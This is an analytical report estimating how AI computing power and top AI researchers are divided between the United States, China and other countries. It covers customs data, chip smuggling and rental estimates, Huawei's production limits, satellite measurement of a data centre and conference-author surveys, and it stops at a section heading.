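Ranking countries by their imports can mislead if the product codes are poorly chosen. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data platform OEC, uses code 8542.31 as a proxy for AI chips and 8471.80 for servers. Countries imported $304 billion of goods under the first code in 2023 and $35 billion under the second. By these figures, Hong Kong and China imported more than the United States. But China needs ordinary processors to assemble much of the world's electronics, and Nvidia uses different codes for its products.

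More detailed codes help, but only within one country. The United States adds four digits of its own to the six-digit international codes. In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, the economist Michael Waugh used a language model to match these ten-digit codes with products that go into building and running AI infrastructure. He finds that such products made up 23 per cent of US imports in 2025. Their value had risen by 73 per cent since 2023, compared with 3 per cent for all other imports. These figures are good evidence of a construction boom, but they don't show how many chips were imported. Researchers also can't apply the American codes to other countries, which divide the six-digit categories in their own ways.

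Price can also help distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones. At Epoch's estimated price of $33,000 to $42,000 per Blackwell chip, a server with eight of them contains at least $264,000 of chips, far more than an ordinary business server costs. If customs records give the number of machines and their total value, a high average price points to AI servers. Price is less helpful when a shipment mixes different machines, or when the records don't show which generation of chip is inside.

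The same chip can also appear in several countries' imports. Suppose Hong Kong imports $100 million of servers and sends $90 million of them on to mainland China. Their combined imports are $190 million, although only $100 million of servers exist. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting each place's exports from its imports, which leaves $10 million in Hong Kong and $90 million on the mainland. OEC warns about re-exports through Hong Kong. Mexico raises a similar problem, since Waugh finds that it is a key market for both American imports and American exports of AI-related products.

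Subtracting a country's exports from its imports to estimate how much computing power it has works only if trading partners report the same trade, and sometimes they don't. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A researcher who used Malaysia's records instead of China's would therefore count $3.2 billion of servers in Malaysia rather than in China.

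The choice makes little difference globally. If all $3.2 billion had been spent on Blackwell chips at Epoch's prices, it would have bought roughly 190,000 to 245,000 H100e, about 1 per cent of all the compute sold by the end of 2025. China has only about 10 per cent of the world's total, so the same servers could change its estimate by around a tenth. They could change the estimate for a smaller country, such as Malaysia, by much more.

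Customs data also record when a chip arrives, which may be well before anyone uses it. Tom's Hardware reports that Asian buyers rushed to import AI hardware from Taiwan in early 2025, ahead of a planned US rule on chip exports, and suggests that some companies were using Malaysia to stockpile it.

### Growing American shares and weaker Chinese chips

Year-by-year figures from the explorer show the United States pulling further ahead. The country received about 60 to 63 per cent of each year's new compute between 2022 and 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and about 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the investor newsletter *Chart of the Week*, published by Banyan Hill.

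These figures are shares of newly added compute, and a country's share of the accumulated total changes more slowly. If the world added another 50 per cent of the compute it has added since 2022, and the United States continued to receive 78 per cent of new compute, the American share of the total would rise only from 72 to 74 per cent.

The annual figures also cast doubt on China's apparent 40 per cent share in the 2022 census. The United States received at least 60 per cent of new compute that year, so China could have received 40 per cent only if every other country received none. Older systems, which the explorer doesn't cover, could have raised China's share of the total stock, but the customs data make thin coverage a more likely explanation for the census figure.

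Banyan Hill also reports that China received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10 per cent of the compute. These figures imply that the average chip in China has about half the rated performance of the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes the difference to export controls and to China's greater reliance on less powerful models. Ranking countries by number of chips instead of H100e would therefore make China look almost twice as strong.

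### Why the three estimates differ

| Method | What it counts | Period | United States | China | US–China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census of clusters | Known large systems, by location | March 2025 | About 75% | About 15% | 5 to 1 |
| Ownership | Chips sold, by the owner's headquarters | End of 2025 | More than 74% | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips | About 14 to 1 |
| Customs and production | New compute, by destination | 2022 to June 2026 | 72% | About 10%, with home-made chips | About 7 to 1 |

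Smuggling explains much of the difference between the 5 and 10 per cent estimates of China's share. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding 660,000 to the chips that Chinese companies officially own would bring China's share of the world total to about 8 per cent, and the ends of the range would give about 6 and 13 per cent. Customs records capture some of the smuggled chips, as the Malaysian servers show, but probably not all. The customs figure also includes foreign companies' data centres in China, which the ownership figure excludes.

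The census gives China a higher share partly because it describes an earlier date, March 2025, before the United States received the large shipments of 2025 and 2026. Those shipments made up a growing part of the world's compute. Uneven coverage could easily explain the remaining difference.

The close agreement on the American share is partly a coincidence. The ownership estimate counts American companies' data centres abroad as American and foreign companies' data centres in the United States as foreign, while the other two estimates count both by location. 何 reports an earlier Epoch estimate of about 75 per cent for the end of 2025, which is as ambiguous as the White House's 74 per cent.

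The customs estimate is the best of the three for how much compute is physically in each country, because it is meant to cover nearly the whole supply, while the census covers at most a fifth. It is also the newest, and it depends on judgements about codes and re-exports, which affect the figures for small countries most.

None of the three estimates measures compute by who uses it. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026 came from chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If the customs figure of 10 per cent represents the other four-fifths, Chinese users have about 12.5 per cent of the world's compute. The American advantage would then be less than six to one, if the rented chips are outside the United States. This calculation is rough because it combines two different models.

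These ratios matter for arguments such as Parrack's, which relies on a nine-to-one American lead in compute. His figure falls within the range of estimates from the three methods, but a five-to-one lead would leave the United States much less spare compute for safety work than a fourteen-to-one lead.

### Europe, Japan, the Gulf and South-East Asia

The customs estimate implies that all countries other than the United States and China together have about 18 per cent of the world's compute. This group includes Europe, Japan, the Gulf states, South-East Asia and India. Any one country would need more than half of that 18 per cent to overtake China.

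In the census, the other countries' share was only about 10 per cent. Their share may have grown since March 2025, or the census may have missed many of their data centres because they were too small or too little publicised.

Several South-East Asian countries have imported unusually many AI chips for the size of their economies. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US security official, ranks Singapore third in the world by this measure, Malaysia fourth, Thailand fifth and Indonesia eighth. He thinks these countries took over demand that previously came from China.

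A country can rank high on this list with little compute, because the ranking is relative to the size of its economy. A country with an economy one-fiftieth the size of America's would rank equal to America if it imported one-fiftieth as many chips. McGuire also describes the region as a smuggling hub, so some of these imports may not have stayed there.

### Who controls the compute in a country

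A government has some power over the data centres on its territory, but other governments may have power over them too. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute use the term "compute sovereignty" for this problem. They distinguish between where a country's data centres are, the nationality of the company that runs them, and the nationality of the company that supplied the chips.

If Amazon ran a data centre in Germany with Nvidia chips, the location would be German, but the provider and chip vendor would be American. The German government could inspect the data centre or cut off its electricity. The US government could put pressure on Amazon or stop Nvidia from selling the chips needed for an expansion. If a German company ran the data centre instead, the US government would keep only the second of these two powers. A Chinese company's data centre in China with Huawei chips would have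 a Chinese location, provider and chip vendor, although the chips might contain foreign parts.

In November 2026, the US government issued a new rule on rented compute. ChinaTalk explains that suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The rule treats a company as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. A Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia could therefore lose its supply of chips because of who its customers are. ChinaTalk doubts whether the government will enforce the rule.

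In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) make a similar distinction for the whole AI supply chain. They divide the chain into 137 elements and record separately which ones a country's companies take part in and which ones take place on its territory. Switzerland has nine recorded positions through its companies but only one on its territory. Vietnam has one through its companies and four on its territory, including the assembly and testing of semiconductors for other firms. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of position is enough to show government control.

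Governments also have limited control over data centres owned by domestic companies. Pilz and colleagues found that the private sector's share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. Most American AI computing power therefore belongs to a few companies, and the US government can't simply direct it to a national project.

### Money as a proxy

Commentators often compare countries by investment because investment figures are easier to find than chip counts. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index, which put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. This ratio of 23 to one is far larger than any of the compute ratios.

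Counts of private investment understate what Chinese AI companies receive, partly because they leave out state money, which makes up much of China's investment. Central and local governments set up "guidance funds", which combine public money with money from state-owned companies, banks and private investors, and put it into industries the government wants to develop.

Adding the guidance funds to the private total would not fix the problem. The funds often invest through venture capital firms, so some of their money may already appear in the private figures. Many also raise less than they announce, and most invest in other industries as well as AI.

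Private investment figures also leave out what large companies spend from their own revenue, which pays for many of the chips. Heffernan reports that Goldman Sachs projected the five American hyperscalers would spend about $764 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects, compared with about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. The American total is about 7.5 times the Chinese one, close to the ratio in the customs estimate for compute. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms have about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

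Investment in AI companies and spending on infrastructure also overlap, so adding them together would count some of the same activity twice. For example, OpenAI spends part of the money it raises on renting chips from Microsoft or Oracle, whose spending on data centres counts towards the hyperscalers' total.

Of these measures, infrastructure spending is the closest to computing power, but a dollar doesn't buy the same amount of compute in China as in the United States. Export controls keep Chinese companies from freely buying the best American chips, so China could spend much more without a matching rise in its share of the world's compute.

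## China's home-made, smuggled and rented chips

Official sales cover only part of the compute that Chinese companies use. Huawei and other Chinese firms make AI chips in China, smugglers bring banned ones into the country, and some companies rent chips in data centres abroad. Researchers estimate the number of home-made chips from what factories can produce, and the number of smuggled chips from court cases and reports on the black market. They have much less evidence about rented chips.

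### What limits Huawei's production

Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. An AI chip combines one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with memory that feeds them data. The best chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another. Huawei can't finish a chip without both parts, so the scarcer one sets the limit:

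finished chips = share that survives packaging × the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

The supply of dies depends on how many silicon wafers a factory processes, how many dies fit on each wafer, and what share of the dies work (the yield). Huawei's best chip of 2025, the 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and about 80 dies of that size fit on a standard wafer. If SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, processed 10,000 wafers a month for Huawei and 30 per cent of the dies worked, Huawei would get 240,000 working dies a month, enough for 120,000 chips before packaging losses. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put SMIC's total capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026.

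Yield falls steeply as dies get larger, because a single defect can ruin a die and larger dies are more likely to contain one. In Epoch AI's example, if 70 per cent of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip worked, the same density of defects would leave only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies working. By the same calculation, about 18 per cent of the 910C's dies and about 35 per cent of 400-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei switched to dies of about 400 square millimetres for its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, and Epoch thinks yield was the likely reason.

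Besides the dies SMIC made for it, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes Nvidia's chips, by using a shell company in breach of US export controls. Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out by about mid-2026, but they also expected SMIC to have enough capacity by then to replace it. They therefore concluded that a shortage of memory rather than of logic dies would hold Huawei back.

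Chinese firms had also stockpiled memory, buying about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung shipped 7 million of these in the month between the announcement of the controls and the deadline. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. Patel and colleagues thought it would be gone by the end of 2025. They expected China's main memory maker, CXMT, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They therefore predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than the 805,000 they estimated for 2025.

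Epoch now estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million in 2026:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory of a kind that CXMT already makes in volume | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The earlier forecast was close on Chinese-made HBM but too low overall, mainly because Huawei designed a chip, the 950PR, that doesn't need HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for running leading models at scale. Huawei uses the 950PR for the stage when a model reads the prompt, because that depends less on memory speed than writing the answer does.

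Epoch's estimate of how many more chips Huawei could make from the stockpile depends heavily on assumptions. The 13 million stacks hold 208 million gigabytes, and Epoch assumes Huawei received 80 per cent of that, or about 166 million. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million, including memory lost in packaging. The remaining 45 million gigabytes would supply about 280,000 chips after similar losses. Epoch adds another 150,000 chips because it thinks smuggled memory replaced part of the stockpile in 2025. If Huawei had received 90 per cent of the stacks instead of 80, it could make about 130,000 more chips.

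The estimate for smuggled memory is even weaker. Epoch bases it on the unusual revenue of two Samsung distributors, which analysts suspect of selling restricted HBM to China, and converts that revenue into gigabytes at an assumed $15 each. It calls the result "highly speculative". The largest item in the table, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a press report about Huawei's plans. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, which supports the total but not the mix of chips.

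### From under 4 per cent of Nvidia's output to about 1 per cent

The mix matters because the chips differ in speed. An Ascend 950 has about half the rated speed of an H100, so the 1.07 million in the table provide about 540,000 H100e. The 910Cs provide another 340,000, bringing the total to 880,000 H100e. Epoch expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4 per cent as much compute. Even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges, that figure would reach only 6 per cent.

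In practice, Huawei's disadvantage is probably larger because its software is less mature. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Other Chinese companies also design AI chips. Epoch assumes Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of the AI compute China produces, which would put the national total for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100e.

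Epoch also estimates that Huawei's output could be around 1 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028, assuming that Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM. The 2026 figure is much higher because it includes stockpiled, smuggled and slower memory. With Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei's output would rise from about half a per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1 per cent in 2028.

The 1 per cent also depends on several other assumptions. Epoch expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, and Huawei's share of that HBM to fall from 75 to 65 per cent as other Chinese designers compete for it. It allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. It also assumes that Nvidia gets 44 per cent of the world's HBM in 2028, enough to produce nearly 100 million H100e, against about 1 million for Huawei.

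Epoch splits the gap in compute production between Nvidia and Huawei into memory supply and compute per gigabyte of memory. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and its chips have 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, so it makes about 200 times as much compute. By 2028 Nvidia's memory advantage shrinks to 11 times, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte grows to about nine times because its chips improve faster, so it still makes about 100 times as much compute.

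The assumption that Huawei will have no other memory is the easiest to doubt, since most of its 2026 chips depend on other memory. Epoch calculates that smuggling ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supply would raise Huawei's output in 2028 to about 11 per cent of Nvidia's, but would cost more than $40 billion. Huawei could also build more chips with slower memory, although its published plans include no such chips. The 1 per cent figure is therefore better read as a scenario in which export controls on memory work than as a forecast.

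The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is more pessimistic about Huawei. It says that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half of Nvidia's output. It calculates that selling China 3 million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the sale would be more than three times Huawei's 2026 output. If the calculation is right, American decisions on legal exports could change China's total compute more than Huawei's progress does.

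### Measuring a Huawei data centre from above

Production models estimate how many chips Huawei could make, but not whether they are running. Satellite images can help determine this at individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of computing equipment by August 2026.

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment on a building indicates how much power its computers can draw. Epoch identified two of Horinger's three zones as AI sites because their buildings had enough cooling, and excluded the third. It then checked whether each building was working by looking for spinning fans, which leave coloured traces in satellite images because the camera records different colours at slightly different moments. Epoch also looked for parked cars, cranes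 and water vapour above the cooling towers.

Epoch used these signs to track the site's growth. In June 2025 one building was running, with about 19,000 H100e. In March 2026 a second building had cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch did not count it. By May its fans were turning, and Epoch raised its estimate to 41,000 H100e. A third building brought the total to 81,000 in August.

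Estimating a site's compute from its power requires knowing which chips it uses. Epoch thinks the site uses Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, and its figures imply about 2,100 watts per H100e, almost twice the figure for OpenAI's fleet. A researcher who assumed the chips were American would conclude that the same 170 megawatts supported about 156,000 H100e. Epoch also lowers its capacity estimate for each building because only about 76 per cent of the server racks in the district are reportedly occupied. If Horinger's racks were full, it would have about 107,000 H100e.

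For buildings under construction, Epoch relies more on announcements. One building, which it expects to open in early 2028, can reportedly hold 100,000 Ascend 950s. At half an H100e per chip and 76 per cent occupancy, that gives about 38,000 H100e. Epoch projects about 141,000 H100e for the whole site by then.

Even so, Horinger's current capacity is only 7 per cent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. This is a better guide to the largest single sites than to the two countries' totals, since China could spread its chips over many smaller data centres. Horinger holds the equivalent of only about 9 per cent of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, which is too little to confirm that estimate.

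### Smuggled chips

The United States banned the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, which gave Chinese buyers another reason to turn to smugglers. Isabel Juniewicz's *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how much compute smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, by looking at both chips that left legal supply chains abroad and chips on sale in China.

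At the foreign end, she added up allegations from indictments and press investigations, which cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of that compute. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. Epoch counts these as 141,000 H100e. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and Epoch counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100e.

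Neither case proves that all these chips reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly claims that only $510 million of servers did, though other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion did. Epoch uses a range from half to the full amount for Supermicro, and allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. It must also allow for smuggling that nobody has discovered:

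smuggled compute = alleged diversions × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch's median estimate is that 25 per cent of smuggled compute is detected, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median for total smuggled compute is 530,000 H100e, which corresponds to roughly 130,000 H100e of detected chips that arrived. The same 130,000 would imply a total of about 160,000 if investigators had detected 80 per cent of the smuggling, and 1.3 million if they had detected 10 per cent. Epoch considers both rates possible, so the estimate depends more on the detected share than on any single court case.

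Some evidence suggests that much chip smuggling goes undetected. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found diverted chips in just six months of government records. It counted only chips the records explicitly mentioned, and says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

The estimate from the Chinese end multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors of banned chips in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. Some traded a few dozen chips a month, while others described orders of hundreds or thousands. If 75 sellers each sold 1,500 chips a year, the total would be about 112,000. Epoch thinks about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would raise the total to about 137,000 chips a year.

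Epoch uses wide ranges for these numbers, such as 204 to 12,000 chips a year per seller. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. To combine the methods, Epoch repeatedly draws a value from each and averages the two, giving more weight to the foreign end. This produces the median of 660,000 H100e and the interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging tends to narrow an interval because high and low draws partly cancel out, so the combined range may understate the uncertainty.

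Other researchers have arrived at somewhat lower figures. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, made an estimate for 2024, and a ChinaTalk analyst extended it to 2025:

| H100e smuggled | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
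| Both years | | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

For 2024, Epoch estimates about 24 per cent more chips than CNAS but 54 per cent more compute, because it thinks a larger share were H100s and H200s rather than older A100s. For 2025, it differs from ChinaTalk mainly in assuming more Blackwell chips. The intervals overlap heavily, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent studies, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch took some of its numbers and its method for the Chinese end from CNAS.

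### Checking against Malaysia's trade records

Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on prosecutors or journalists. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. An exporter in Malaysia who breaks US rules has a reason to hide where the servers are going. The importer has less reason to hide it, because selling these chips isn't illegal in China.

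But trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. If a Malaysian factory sends servers to China through Singapore or Hong Kong, Malaysia may record an export to the place of transit while China records an import from Malaysia. The two countries may also file the same machine under different product codes, or differ in how they treat goods that pass through free-trade zones. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, but this would explain only a small part of a sixfold difference. If a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, the two countries may count it in different years.

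Researchers could test some of these explanations. A gap that existed before the United States tightened its controls would point to differences in record-keeping. If Malaysia recorded extra exports to Singapore or Hong Kong of about the same value, transit would be the likely cause. A high price per machine would suggest AI servers, though some could contain chips that were legal at the time, such as the H20.

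Malaysia imported large numbers of servers. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems there in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. But Malaysia was also building its own data centres, so these figures don't show how many servers were then shipped elsewhere.

The difference amounts to roughly 200,000 H100e at Blackwell prices. If smuggling explains all of it, this route would account for nearly a third of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling, which is plausible. This figure can't be added to the median, because Epoch may have already counted some of these servers.

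### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

A Chinese company can also use banned chips without bringing them into China. Fortune (2025) relayed a report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Most customers don't need to travel, since they can use rented chips over the internet.

No national total captures the compute that China rents, because customs records and ownership data don't show who uses a chip. Only the provider and its customers know that, and a customer may be a local subsidiary or an intermediary acting for a Chinese parent. The amount can also change as soon as a contract ends, without any chip moving. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses this compute unless providers have to identify their customers.

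Such rentals seemed to be legal until late 2026. A US rule of October 2023 barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't say whether renting out the chips counted. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing from an American law firm, the government had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

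The US Commerce Department closed this route with the licensing rule described in the previous section. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts renting large amounts of compute to Chinese customers. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

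The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. This requirement is aimed at smuggling as much as rental, because the Department thinks chips sent to these countries are unusually likely to end up elsewhere.

The rule's limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. This measure multiplies a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, which gives an H100 a score of about 15,800. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The two numbers agree if each of those chips is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100.

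Chinese companies can still rent some compute without a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or a group that shares resources. So a hundred separate data centres could each stay just below the limit and together provide about 75,000 H100e. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether a rented chip is ranking videos or training a language model.

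Better records may be one result. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the US government expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). But some operators may become more secretive. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports the government now claims these rentals have been illegal since 2023, so a company that reveals past business with Chinese customers could be admitting to a violation.

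### Adding up China's compute

Chinese companies officially owned about 1 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips raises this to about 1.66 million, or 8 per cent of the world's 20 million. The world total stays the same because Epoch had already counted the smuggled chips among Nvidia's sales.

The official figure of a million H100e may be too low. Epoch's smuggling report says that 300,000 H100e would be about a quarter of the compute China had bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million. If a 910B provides half as much compute as a 910C, the Ascends that Patel and colleagues counted for 2024 and 2025 add up to nearly 800,000 H100e. Legal H20 imports add another 220,000, which brings the total to a million before counting chips from other Chinese makers or earlier purchases from Nvidia. If the figure is 1.2 million,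 China's share including smuggled chips would be about 9 per cent.

Both results are close to the customs-based estimate of about 10 per cent. Epoch's announcement of that estimate doesn't mention smuggled chips, but customs data would include any that importers declared, so adding all 660,000 H100e would count those chips twice. The customs estimate also covers a different period, so a difference of one or two percentage points is weak evidence of how much smuggling it misses.

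These figures all exclude the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of the compute Chinese companies use, as of November 2026. If so, the 1.66 million H100e would be the other four-fifths, and the total would be about 2.1 million, or about 10 per cent of the world's compute. The customs figure is also about 10 per cent, but this is a coincidence, because it leaves out rented chips.

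## How AI researchers are counted by country and company

Researchers are harder to count than chips because they differ in skill and there are no manufacturers' figures to draw on. Most comparisons of countries count people who publish at a leading AI conference. By that measure, the number working in China overtook the number working in the United States between 2022 and 2025. Comparisons of companies use staff numbers, author lists and pay, and these measures mostly favour American developers.

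### Sampling the authors of conference papers

MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, began the best-known series of counts of AI researchers in 2020 with its Global AI Talent Tracker. The tracker used researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a yearly machine-learning conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. MacroPolo considered these researchers to be roughly the top fifth of the field.

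*Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes how MacroPolo's staff randomly picked 175 accepted papers from the 2019 conference, with 675 authors, and 186 from the 2022 conference, with 867 authors. They searched LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources to record where each author earned their first degree and highest graduate degree, where they work now, and the country where their employer is headquartered. Hong Kong counts as part of China.

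MacroPolo gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points for 2022. This fits a sample of 186 papers, since 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 186) is about 7 points. A sample of 867 independent people would give a margin of about 3 points, but the wider margin is more realistic because co-authors often work at the same institution.

Suppose a researcher earns her first degree in Shanghai and a doctorate in Pittsburgh, then joins Google in California. She later moves to the American office of Tencent, a Chinese technology company, and finally to a Microsoft lab in Beijing.

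| Job | Country of first degree | Country of work | Employer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, California | China | United States | United States |
| Tencent, American office | China | United States | China |
| Microsoft, Beijing | China | China | United States |

A researcher who took her first degree in China and works at Google counts as Chinese talent by first degree and American talent by employer. The first degree is only a proxy for origin. If she had grown up in Shanghai but taken her first degree in Pittsburgh, MacroPolo would have counted her as American by both measures.

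### China's rise from 11 to about 40 per cent

In MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), China's share of first degrees rose from 29 per cent in 2019 to 47 per cent in 2022. The American share in 2022 was about 18 per cent, according to the technology news site OODA Loop. The United States still employed more of these researchers than any other country. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, report that the share of sampled authors working at American institutions fell from 59 per cent in 2019 to 42 per cent in 2022, while China's share rose from 11 to 28 per cent.

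Two groups have since repeated the exercise for the 2025 conference. The Economist took a random sample of 600 papers. The newest study, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (September 2026), used AI tools to look up about 40 per cent of all the authors. According to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, Ma and Yang also used a larger sample for 2022, with 3,153 authors.

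| Study and conference year | Authors | First degree in China | First degree in US | Work in China | Work in US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo, 2019 | 675 | 29% | 20% | 11% | 59% |
| MacroPolo, 2022 | 867 | 47% | 18% | 28% | 42% |
| Carnegie Endowment, 2022 | 3,153 | 46% | 20% | 27% | 46% |
| The Economist, 2025 | Almost 4,000 | 51% | 12% | 37% | 32% |
| Carnegie Endowment, 2025 | 10,280 | 57% | 13% | 41% | 34% |

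In both 2025 studies, more of these researchers work in China than in the United States, by a margin of 16 to 19 per cent. The studies' figures for first degrees differ by six percentage points. A random sample of 600 papers has a margin of error of about four points, so chance may not explain the whole difference. The Carnegie sample is larger, but it depends on authors who keep structured online profiles of their education and jobs, as the Hindustan Times points out. If those authors differ from the rest, a larger sample doesn't remove the bias.

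The United States' share of NeurIPS authors fell between 2022 and 2025, but the estimated number working there rose. The conference had 9,617 authors in 2022 and 25,677 in 2025. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports the Carnegie shares, which, applied to all authors, give about 4,500 people working in the United States in 2022 and 8,800 in 2025. China's number rose from about 2,600 to 10,400. Some of this growth may reflect a larger conference rather than more researchers of the same standard.

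The Carnegie Endowment also reports that the United States had a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. The US figure is close to the difference of 2,147 between the number of authors in the sample who worked in the United States (about 3,516) and the number who had taken their first degree there (1,369). The net gain therefore compares where people began their studies with where they work now, and the moves may have taken place over decades rather than in a single year.

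Readers looking for MacroPolo's data may also find *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, a web page labelled version 3.0. It is not a reliable source, because its results contradict both MacroPolo's for 2022 and Carnegie's for 2025, and it names no researchers who could explain the difference.

### The result depends on who counts as a top researcher

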